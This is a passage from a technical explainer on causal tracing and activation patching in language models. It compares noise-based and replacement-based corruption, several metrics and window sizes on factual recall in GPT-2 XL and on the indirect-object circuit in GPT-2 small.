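The first two rows aren't directly comparable because a hidden state at layer 15 contains the clean embedding and every contribution up to that layer, while a window centred on layer 17 contains only the ten MLP outputs from layers 13 to 22. The MLPs also computed those outputs in the clean run, from inputs to which attention had already added information about the rest of the name, so the 6.6 points include some of the effect of earlier attention layers. The window spans about a fifth of the network, so it locates the effect only roughly (the next section discusses the window size).

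### Freezing the MLPs

A second test asks whether a restored state still works if the MLPs above it can't respond to it. Meng and colleagues first stored the output of every MLP at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that token as before, but forced the MLPs there to keep their stored outputs. If $m_*$ stands for a stored output, the state at a higher layer $k$ becomes

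$$h_i^{(k)} = h_{i,\,\text{clean}}^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} a_i^{(j)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} m_{i,*}^{(j)}$$

Attention still responds to the clean state, and the rest of the network runs normally. The difference in indirect effect with and without freezing measures how much the restored state's effect depends on later MLPs at the same position.

Freezing the MLPs eliminated the effect of clean states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect of those in higher layers. Meng and colleagues saw no such transition when they froze attention instead. Clean states from early layers apparently have an effect only if the middle MLPs process them, whereas later states already contain the results of that processing.

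The test itself produces part of this pattern. Restoring the state at layer 5 leaves 42 later MLPs frozen, restoring it at layer 40 leaves only seven, and restoring it at the last layer leaves none, so the gap must close somewhere. The evidence comes from where it closes and from the contrast with attention, which has just as many layers to freeze.

Freezing the MLPs withholds their contribution, but it also adds their stored responses to a noisy subject into a clean state. Some of the lost effect may come from that interference, which could be worse with off-distribution noise than with a real prompt. Meng and colleagues didn't separate the interference from the missing contribution.

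### What the frozen-attention test misses

The same two sites appeared in larger models. Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J, with 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, with 44, on the same prompts, excluding those for which the larger model predicted a different object. MLPs again had large effects at the last subject token, and attention dominated at the end of the prompt. But attention in the first few layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may store more of the facts in these models, or that a model with fewer layers may have to assemble the subject's name in one or two layers.

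Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, followed this up with the freezing test in GPT-J, using 501 facts that the model predicts correctly. Freezing attention at the last subject token did not change the curve of indirect effects. Freezing the MLPs produced a large gap from the original curve, which shrank after layer 8. They concluded that the early attention layers probably recognise the name and that attention plays no decisive part in recalling the fact.

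The frozen-attention test is poorly suited to detecting even the first of these roles. In the restored run, only one position receives a clean state. If that position is "Needle", then "Space" remains noisy, and attention at "Needle" reads a damaged "Space" whether or not attention is frozen. Freezing attention can therefore have little effect, even if attention has to collect "Space" in normal operation. Restoring a clean attention output instead inserts what attention collected from an intact "Space". So the two tests can disagree about attention even when both measurements are correct.

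Such a disagreement turned up in other models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated both tests on GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models, with 100 correctly completed facts. Restoring attention outputs in the early layers had a strong effect in the Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. They then froze the layers in which each component's effects were most concentrated, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

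| Model | Attention frozen | MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

In the freezing test alone, attention appears to matter least in the models where restoration had found it important. Choe and colleagues attribute this to information taking other routes when one attention layer is blocked. They therefore tried a harsher intervention. They set the attention or MLP contributions at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's top 50 output tokens were still related to the subject. Removing early attention substantially reduced that number in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model in the table. This is evidence against concluding from the freezing result that attention does nothing. However, the test counts related words rather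 than checking for the correct answer, so it doesn't settle what attention contributes to recalling a particular fact.

The difference doesn't follow model families exactly. LLaMA-3.2-3B also lost many related words when Choe and colleagues removed early attention, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Depth doesn't explain the difference either, since GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL but their traces show no clear early attention effect at the last subject token.

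### Two checks on the early site

The last subject token is also the last noisy token, so an effect there could come from where the noise ends and have little to do with the name. Meng and colleagues tested this by also adding noise to the token after the subject, such as "is" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". The effects fell somewhat, which they attributed to the model losing part of the relation. But the strongest early effects stayed at the last subject token, so where the noise ends can't fully explain them.

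They also compared their traces with integrated gradients, which they applied to hidden states and to MLP and attention outputs. In heatmaps of the magnitudes for their example prompts, high values were scattered, with no clear concentration at the last subject token or in the middle MLPs.

Meng and colleagues take this comparison with gradients to mean that causal tracing is more informative about how the model organises recall. The comparison can't establish which method's results are right, because nobody knew beforehand how the model actually does so. Plotting only the size of the gradient also hides whether a state makes the answer more or less likely. Causal tracing has the advantage of measuring the effect of changing a state, though only under the chosen noise.

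### Prompts that break the pattern

For some prompts, the last subject token isn't decisive, which the average doesn't show. Meng and colleagues give two similar sentences about software made by Microsoft. For "NTFS", the MLPs matter at the last letter, as in the general pattern. For "Windows Media Player", they matter at "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media". The model likewise relies on "Mitsubishi" to predict that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, and largely on "Madame" to predict where Madame de Montesson died. In one of these last two cases, restoring a state at the final subject token even lowered the probability of the answer.

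These exceptions plausibly all occur because part of the subject's name is enough to predict the answer. A model can predict Microsoft from "Windows" without any information specific to the media player. In another example, no part of the subject was decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL might guess the answers to 510 of their 1,209 prompts from superficial cues. For 355 of these, the answer was still among the model's ten most probable tokens after the researchers replaced the subject with a word such as "he" or "it". For 175, the model linked the person's name to the predicted place. For example, it predicted that a man called Giuseppe Angeli was a citizen of Italy. Twenty prompts appear in both groups. About 478 prompts showed neither cue and concerned subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more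 than 1,000 views in 2019, which makes it more likely that the model had memorised the fact.

The filters find only possible shortcuts, since a model may know that Giuseppe Angeli is Italian and also be able to guess it. But the effect of noise on the same prompts suggests that the model does use some of these shortcuts. For 22 of the 1,209 prompts, adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the answer, and in 18 of those 22 the model could predict the answer without the subject. For example, prompts ending in "is affiliated with the religion of" always produced "Islam".

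Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of prompts and traced GPT-2 XL on 1,000 from each:

| Type of prediction | How they selected it | Where restoration helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct, consistent across rewordings, about a well-known subject, no detected shortcut | MLPs in the middle layers at the last subject token |
| Shortcut | Consistent answers about invented subjects, with one detected cue | No single position |
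| Guesswork | An answer of the right type that changes with the wording | Late layers at the last token |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a name or number | Late layers at the last token |

Each restoration was measured as a share of the prompt's total effect, so that prompts with high probabilities wouldn't dominate the average. Only the exact recall prompts clearly reproduced the pattern of the 2022 experiment. When recall, shortcut and guesswork prompts were mixed in roughly equal parts, the average again peaked at the middle MLPs, although two thirds of the prompts came from sets that didn't show this peak on their own.

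This strengthens the link between the early site and recall, because the peak is clearest where the model most plausibly relies on recall. It also means we can't tell from an average over 1,000 prompts how many of them follow the pattern. However, the sets differ in other ways. The exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 distinct facts, and the results changed when Saynova and colleagues chose low-probability predictions, for which the last token mattered more.

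### From a clean state to a stored fact

From their traces, Meng and colleagues hypothesise that the model stores facts in its middle-layer MLPs and retrieves them at the subject's last token. In their account, each of these MLPs receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties that the model has memorised about it. Attention in higher layers then copies the sum of these outputs to the end of the prompt. Citing an earlier finding that transformers tolerate changes in the order of their layers, they also conjecture that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

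When the subject tokens are noisy and the relation is intact, restoring the clean hidden state at the last subject token is often enough to raise the probability of the correct answer. That state is a vector the model computes while reading the prompt. The traces don't show where the model stores the fact, because a stored fact would have to be in the weights, which are the same in all three runs.

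A high indirect effect does not reveal what the vector contains either. A clean state at "Needle" after layer 15 may already encode "Seattle", as hypothesized, or it may encode only that the subject is the Space Needle, in a form that later layers can use to find the city. Restoring the state would bring back "Seattle" in both cases.

The freezing test indicates that the answer depends on something the MLPs do to the early state. They could be looking up the city, or they could equally be combining "Space" and "Needle" into a recognisable landmark, with attention heads reading the result and supplying the city. The probability of the final answer can't settle which is right by itself. Distinguishing them would require evidence that the middle MLPs add information about Seattle that their inputs lack.

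## The same kind of facts with a real alternative subject

The early site in GPT-2 XL is much less pronounced when researchers swap the subject for another real one instead of adding noise to it. Zhang and Nanda ran both experiments on the same 145 pairs of prompts, which they built from CounterFact and another collection of facts by Meng and colleagues. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "Wii MotionPlus is developed by" (Nintendo) and "Chromebook Pixel is developed by" (Google). Each prompt serves once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gives the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%, compared with 27.0% in the original trace.

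In both experiments, Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak there with replacement. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. The peak was also more pronounced with noise in GPT-2 large, a smaller model.

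Zhang and Nanda call it conceivable that noise could lead to illusory results, but they don't claim that the noise results here are illusory or overly inflated. The experiment shows that the two methods disagree, but it can't show which one describes the model better, because nobody has independently measured how much these MLPs contribute.

The early site itself doesn't depend on noise. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts by swapping subjects. Replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé, for example, changes the answer from basketball to soccer. They chose this method on Zhang and Nanda's advice, to avoid the unfamiliar internal states that noise may cause. Mamba is a recurrent language model without attention layers or MLPs, yet restoring its hidden states was again effective in the early-middle layers at the last subject token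 and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, restoring MLP outputs had an effect at the early site but not at the late one.

### Why the peak may be lower

Zhang and Nanda attribute the gap partly to off-distribution inputs. If noise disrupts the later layers, restoring a value may help both by supplying the missing fact and by bringing the vectors closer to normal.

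Another part of the gap may come from how far a restoration has to move the logit difference. On these prompts, the clean run's average logit difference is 6.85. In a replacement experiment, the corrupted run is the clean run of the other prompt, so its average logit difference is −6.85, and a full repair has to raise it by 13.7. If noise left the two answers equally likely, a full repair would have to raise it by only 6.85. A component that adds 1 to the logit difference would then account for about 15% of a full repair with noise but only 7% with replacement.

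Measuring probability can create a similar gap. If replacement pushes the correct answer's probability closer to zero than noise does, the same increase in the answer's logit raises that probability by fewer percentage points. So a component can look weaker with replacement on either measure, even if it does the same thing in both experiments.

This can't be the whole explanation. It accounts for a factor of about two in the logit difference, but the largest gaps Zhang and Nanda found are bigger than that, and in arithmetic the gap is in the opposite direction.

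In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) gave a chat version of Gemma 2, with about 2 billion parameters, a task in which it has to recognise an illogical statement. Noise made the two possible answers about equally likely, whereas replacing the illogical statement with a logical one reversed their probabilities. Yeo and colleagues see this as a sign that noise damages the model's understanding of the task, and they chose replacement for that reason. But a model that understood the task and had lost only the deciding words should also give both answers equal probability. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model lacked information or no longer worked properly.

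### Arithmetic reverses the result

Zhang and Nanda also compared the two corruptions on arithmetic in GPT-J. Each prompt contained two solved problems followed by a third for the model to complete. They used whole numbers up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication, because the model splits large numbers into several tokens. They drew 200 prompts and kept those that GPT-J answered correctly. They either added noise to the two numbers in the last problem or replaced them with random numbers from the same range. In both cases, they then restored one MLP output at a time at the last token of the prompt.

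Replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper for addition and subtraction, but the two methods gave nearly the same result for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda conclude that the choice of corruption can affect a trace rather unpredictably.

The difference in task may not fully explain the reversal. The factual experiment restored five layers at the last subject token, and attention still had to carry the information from there to the end of the prompt. The arithmetic experiment restored a single layer at the position where the model produces its answer. The two experiments also used different models. Still, the results show that noise does not always exaggerate peaks.

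The way researchers measure the effect can itself exaggerate a peak. For arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda also used a measure that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan had devised in 2023. With $r$ as the correct answer, $r'$ as the answer to the replacement prompt, and $P_*$ as the probability in the corrupted run, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{restored}}(r)-P_*(r)}{P_*(r)}+\frac{P_*(r')-P_{\text{restored}}(r')}{P_{\text{restored}}(r')}\right]$$

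This gave an extremely pronounced peak with replacement. The first term divides the gain by the corrupted probability, which is usually tiny with replacement but not with noise. A gain of ten percentage points scores 100 on that term if the correct answer's probability starts at 0.1%, but only 1 if it starts at 10%.

### What each corruption isolates

A replacement experiment traces whatever differs between two prompts and holds the rest fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda use the Colosseum to show how much what the experiment traces depends on the second prompt. The table also includes noise corruption for comparison.

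| Clean prompt | Corrupted version | What differs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | The landmark and its city | Language, sentence form, the kind of subject |
| "The Colosseum is in" | "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language | The landmark |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Which property of the landmark the prompt requests | The landmark and the language |
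| "The Colosseum is in" | Noise on the tokens of "Colosseum" | Everything these tokens convey, to some degree | The other words |

The Italian prompt can reveal components that depend on language because the facts stay the same. Noise on "Colosseum" can't isolate these components because it disturbs both the landmark's name and any clue the name gives about the language. The noise also doesn't provide a second answer, so a restored state can score well without distinguishing one landmark from another.

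Noise can reveal components that a particular swap leaves unchanged, such as those that respond the same way to Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. But the trace can't show that such a component handles political leadership, because noise also disturbs the information about who Merkel is.

Replacing Merkel with a footballer can narrow this down, because the prompts then also differ in whether the subject is a political leader. Comparing the result with the Biden swap would help separate components that track the person from those that track the role. A series of swaps can therefore recover much of what noise captures in a single run, and the researcher knows what changed each time. No swap of this kind can capture the effect of a property that all the candidates share. For instance, every replacement may be a well-formed name, while a noisy embedding may not register as a name at all.

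Researchers can also test what the restored values contain by choosing which prompt supplies them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies how models pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. In one control experiment, the clean values come from a prompt with the same rule but entirely different tokens. If these values still restore the correct answer, their useful content must not depend on the particular tokens. This control works however the researcher corrupts the other prompt.

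### The choice of measure

Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of the prompts, again in windows of five layers. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token mattered more.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

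With either corruption, the last subject token looks more important when effects are measured by probability than by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger effect than the last subject token. The claim that GPT-2 XL processes a fact mainly at the end of the subject's name therefore depends partly on using probability as the measure. Zhang and Nanda found the same difference between the two measures with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

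The relation between logits and probabilities can explain at least part of this. Suppose one restoration adds 1 to the logit of the correct answer and another adds 4. If the corrupted probability is 10%, the second restoration raises it by about 6 times as many percentage points as the first. If the corrupted probability is 1%, it raises it by about 21 times as many. Measuring in probability therefore exaggerates the larger contribution, and more so when the corruption is severe. This fits the table, where changing from logit difference to probability multiplies the ratio by 3.5 with replacement and by 2.3 with noise.

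Neither noise nor replacement is simply a weaker version of the other. Noise gives a higher peak across the layers at the last subject token, but going by the ratios, replacement gives that token more weight relative to the middle of the name. However, the sums include the first layers, where Zhang and Nanda found large effects that they disregard because GPT-2's first MLP strongly influences the output in any task.

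### The size of the window

The peak in the middle layers also depends on restoring several layers together. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP output at a time at the last subject token, the peak was weak or absent with either corruption and either measure. They then added up these single-layer effects over adjacent layers and compared the sums with the effect of restoring the same layers jointly. With noise and probability, as in the original trace, the joint peak was higher at every window size:

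| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by peak of the sums |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Zhang and Nanda offer two possible reasons. First, when a single MLP is restored, the MLPs above it still receive a mostly corrupted vector, and their outputs may counteract the repair. Restoring a window of MLPs suppresses this effect in the layers it covers. Second, several layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone.

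Measuring effects in probability can produce such a gap even if the layers don't interact. Suppose five MLPs each add 0.5 to the logit of the correct answer, which has a probability of 10% in the corrupted run. Restoring each one separately raises the probability by about 5.5 percentage points, for a sum of about 27. Restoring all five together adds 2.5 to the logit and raises the probability by about 47 points, or 1.7 times the sum. This is close to the measured ratio for five layers, though that could be a coincidence. Across their combinations of measure, corruption and window size, Zhang and Nanda typically found a joint peak at least 20% higher than the peak of the sums, so the shape of the probability curve is unlikely to be the only cause.

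A peak from a window is therefore evidence about the whole group of layers. One layer could produce most of the effect, or all of them could contribute a little. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

### What a suitable pair costs

Replacement requires prompts whose tokens line up, because the researcher copies a value from one position to the same position in another run. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines how models recover from damaged inputs. Its patching experiments cover replaced words, misspelled words, but not dropped words or inserted distractions, because the last two change the number of tokens. They also exclude any pair of prompts of unequal length. This rule may well exclude Heimersheim and Nanda's Italian prompt, since its words needn't split into as many tokens as the English ones.

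Cutting the longer text to the length of the shorter one only partly solves the problem. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses. The training data for these models already contain a preferred and a rejected response to the same request, so nobody has to construct the pairs. When the two responses differ in length, the library copies values only up to the end of the shorter one. But once the responses diverge, the twentieth token of one may have a different role from the twentieth token of the other.

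Even when the two prompts in a pair have the same length and sentence form, they may differ in more ways than intended. One of Zhang and Nanda's pairs asks for the continent of Schreckhorn, a mountain, and of Afghanistan, a country. Patching between these prompts can reveal components that distinguish mountains from countries as well as those that distinguish Europe from Asia.

The opposite problem arises when the alternative is too similar. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) study a transformer that receives numerical data and outputs a formula. They rejected noise because it produces off-distribution values, and compared three other ways of corrupting the model's internal values. Unlike causal tracing, their experiments put the corrupted values into the clean run. The narrowest method took values from a single related example, with cosine in place of sine. When they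 replaced every component's values this way, sine was still among the model's three most probable tokens in 70% of cases. Replacing every value with its average over 1,000 equations reduced this to zero.

These results depend on how success is defined. In the cosine example, sine was never the model's first choice, so the replacement worked perfectly if judged by the first choice alone. The model has only about 20 tokens to choose from, which makes it easier for a related one to stay in the top three. Van Breda and Acar recommend averages and warn against using a single related replacement without first checking that it disrupts the prediction enough. Researchers who swap one landmark for another can check this by confirming that the total effect is large.

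Experimenters who write their sentences from a template can make a second prompt by changing one noun, as in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), where "linguist" becomes "actor". Other tasks have no obvious second prompt. *Reason to Rote* (2025) pairs each example with another chosen at random. This is easy, but the two examples may differ in many ways, so the average no longer traces one chosen property. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) covers tasks that may not have a correct answer. Patching between examples with different correct answers is then undefined, so the paper proposes using the model's own response as the second input.

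Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible and consider noise an alternative if the tokens can't be aligned or no analogous ones exist. Logit difference can still be used with noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) takes the wrong answer from CounterFact, where every record includes a false object. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the correct answer is "Virginia" and the wrong one is "Milan". This provides a second answer, but nothing in the noisy prompt points to Milan, so the measure can't show that a restored state distinguishes one real subject from another.

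### Experiments that need a second answer

Some recent experiments use a real alternative because their logic requires one. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can recall a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they chose Bill Gates as the alternative, with "English" as his answer. In general, the alternative has to match the subject in type, number of tokens and position.

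They first find the earliest layer after which the representation of "Angela Merkel" needs no further processing, meaning they can copy its state there into all higher layers and still get "German". In their illustration, this is layer 9. They then test which earlier layers they can skip by feeding the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly into a later layer and filling the skipped layers with values from the Gates run. Jumping to layer 5 gives "English", so that jump skips something necessary. Jumping to layer 4 preserves "German", and the output of layer 4 can then go straight to layer 8.

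The wrong answer, "English", indicates that the model used the information about Gates from the skipped layers. If these layers held noisy values instead, a failed jump would only make "German" less likely, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the model lacked information about Merkel or the noise had disrupted its computation.

Hochman and colleagues found that several layers were necessary for most of the facts they studied, and that these layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that was sufficient. This fits the weak effects of single MLPs in GPT-2 XL, although the models and the procedure are different. It also suggests that a window of adjacent layers may include some that a given fact doesn't need. The method still produces off-distribution inputs, because using two real prompts ensures that each original run is normal but not that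 a mixture of them is. Layer 4 normally receives a vector that has passed through all the layers below it, but here it receives a bare embedding.

Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, use noise to find relevant states and real alternatives to test what those states do. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, they added noise to the subject, the relation, or both, and restored one hidden state at a time. After noise on the subject, restoration was effective mostly at the subject's tokens in the early to middle layers. Noise on the relation gave a similar result at the relation's tokens. When both were noisy, restoration was effective in the middle to late layers at the last token of the prompt.

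Some of this pattern follows from the set-up. If a subject is a single token, restoring its state before any layer has processed it undoes all the damage, whatever the model does later. High scores in the earliest layers are therefore weak evidence about where the model uses the subject.

In the second stage, Wang and Xu exchanged the selected states between prompts with different subjects, different relations, or both. Two example prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The currency of Japan is". If the states at "France" act only as the subject, replacing them with those from "Japan" should change the first answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo". If the states at "capital" act only as the relation, replacing them with those from "currency" should change it to "euro". Wang and Xu report that their results support this division of roles. Noise could not have tested it, because the prediction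 is about which new answer appears, and a rise in the probability of "Paris" would be compatible with either role.

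## Tasks whose circuits were already known

The comparison on facts couldn't show whether noise or replacement gives the more accurate result. For some other tasks, researchers have already mapped the circuit, the small set of components mostly responsible for performing the task, so results can be partially checked against it. Zhang and Nanda compared the two corruptions on three such tasks, checking which attention heads each one found and whether those heads belong to the mapped circuit.

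### The circuit for indirect objects

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The subject, "John", appears twice, and the correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The task's circuit is familiar enough that GPT-5 can describe its main parts, in an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

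The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", Duplicate Token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads record the same information by attending to the token after the first "John". At the last token of the prompt, S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to make the Name Mover heads attend less to "John". The Name Movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

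In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from 0.

| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0 and, less clearly, 0.10 | Detect the repeated name |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 and, less clearly, 5.8, 5.9 | Detect it through the token after its first mention |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
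| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The other ten are two Previous Token heads, which the induction heads rely on, and eight Backup Name Movers. The backups take over if the regular Name Movers fail. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

The circuit used as ground truth is incomplete. It keeps 87% of the logit difference when all other heads are fixed at their average outputs. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference. They also didn't map the MLPs.

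Judging results against the known circuit may also favour token replacement over Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues found the circuit's heads with path patching, which inserts a component's value from another prompt along one chosen route through the model and leaves the other routes unchanged. Their other prompt was an ordinary sentence with three unrelated names, so the circuit could be missing heads that respond to noise but not to a change of names.

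### The heads that each corruption finds

Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John". They either replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer, or added Gaussian noise at 3σ to its embedding. They then restored the output of one attention head at a time, at all positions, and averaged the effects over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads.

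This rule is relative, so one strong head can raise the threshold above the effects of weaker ones. If one head had an effect of 1 and the other 143 had none, the threshold would be about 0.17. If the effects were random and normally distributed, six or seven of the 144 heads would still pass. The number of detected heads is therefore much less informative than which heads they are.

| Measure | Replacement | Noise |
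|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Helpful: 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9. Harmful: 10.7, 11.10 | Helpful: 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9. Harmful: 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | Helpful: 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9. Harmful: 10.7 | Helpful: 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6. Harmful: 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Helpful: 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9. Harmful: 10.7, 11.10 | Helpful: 5.5, 7.9, 8.6. Harmful: 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

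Every head in the table belongs to the circuit. The chance of this with seven randomly chosen heads is about three in a million, so both corruptions find real parts of the mechanism. With logit difference, noise does slightly better, finding every head that replacement finds plus head 3.0, a Duplicate Token head. Both corruptions miss most of the circuit, including two of the three Name Movers.

When probability is the metric, replacement misses the Negative Name Mover 11.10, because it leaves "Mary" at only 3%, which cannot fall much further. Restoring 11.10 lowered the probability by 2.2 percentage points, less than the 2.7-point threshold for a harmful head. Noise leaves "Mary" at 13%, so harmful heads can lower the probability further. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.05%. Probability then detected neither Negative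 Name Mover, but logit difference still could.

The strongest evidence against using noise is the result for head 0.10. According to Wang and colleagues, this head attends from the second "John" to the first and helps the model find the answer. But after noise is added, restoring the head's clean output makes the answer worse by all three measures, although the effect on logit difference is too small to count as a detection. Replacement shows no such negative effect. Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely removes the head's attention to the first "John". They suggest that noise affects early heads most, and head 0.10 is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy embedding directly.

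The lost attention alone doesn't show that the head is malfunctioning, since we wouldn't expect even a working head to attend to an earlier "John" if it can't detect "John". The lost attention also doesn't explain the wrong sign, because the restored run uses the head's clean output. The harm must therefore come from how the rest of the noisy run processes that output.

The answer key is also less certain for this head than for most others. Wang and colleagues measured its benefit along a single route, through the keys of the S-Inhibition heads, which help determine where those heads attend. The other two Duplicate Token heads had opposite effects through these keys and through the S-Inhibition heads' values, which determine what those heads copy. Restoring a head measures its effect along all routes together, so its overall effect could differ in sign from its effect along one of them.

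### Does noise disrupt the mechanism?

To test whether noise causes off-distribution behaviour, Zhang and Nanda looked at the attention of the Name Movers from the last token. In the clean run, these heads give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacement preserves this pattern, with the two names exchanged. After noise, the heads give 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise removes the relevant information and also disrupts the mechanism.

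But divided attention is weak evidence for off-distribution behaviour, because an intact mechanism could divide its attention too. If the sentence doesn't show who gives the book, either person could receive it. Wang and colleagues saw a similar shift without any noise when they gave the Name Movers the S-Inhibition signals from sentences with three unrelated names. Attention moved from "Mary" to the first "John".

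Restoring the S-Inhibition heads provides stronger evidence. These heads normally signal to the Name Movers which name to avoid, so their clean values should supply the missing information. On the scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, restoring them brought the logit difference to 1.04 with replacement but only 0.49 with noise. The Name Movers' attention also returned almost to normal with replacement, but not with noise.

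Noise seems to do more than remove information, because otherwise this repair should have been easier after noise than after replacement. After replacement, the other components still represent Mary as the giver, yet restoring the heads recovers the full answer. After noise, the other components shouldn't favour either name. The gap between the two repairs is even larger in logits. A full repair after replacement raises the logit difference by about 7.1, from −3.56 to 3.56. If noise leaves the two names with equal logits, a full repair raises the difference by only 3.56, and restoring the heads achieves less than half of that.

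Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in the opposite direction, putting S-Inhibition outputs from altered sentences into runs on intact ones. They changed the order of the names, the names themselves, or both, which let them separate the signal for the repeated name's position from the signal for its identity. The resulting logit differences, given in the table, also suggest that these heads nearly control the answer when both prompts are real.

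| Identity signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting both signals almost completely reverses the answer. With $p$ equal to 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $n$ equal to 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, the values are close to

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

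The model therefore relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it is. Adding noise to the second "John" couldn't have shown this, because it damages both signals at once.

Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also reaches the Name Movers by other routes, so clean S-Inhibition values can't correct them. The incomplete repair fits this explanation, but they call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model. A useful control would replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Alice". Like the noised sentence, this one would lack a repeated name, but it would still be ordinary text. If restoring the S-Inhibition heads repaired this run fully, the poor result with noise would be due to the noise itself. If it repaired only about half, the loss of the repeated name would be enough to explain the poor result.

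A trace won't necessarily identify the wrong heads even if noise disrupts the Name Movers. In the same experiment, with logit difference as the metric, tracing with noise identified all seven heads that tracing with replacement did.

### Corrupting the other two names

In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" but left the second "John" intact. Replacing these names gives a sentence such as "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to", while adding noise damages the embeddings of both names.

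| Measure | Replacement | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Helpful: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0. Harmful: 10.7, 11.10 | Helpful: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0. Harmful: 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | Helpful: 9.9 | Helpful: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| KL divergence | Helpful: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Helpful: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

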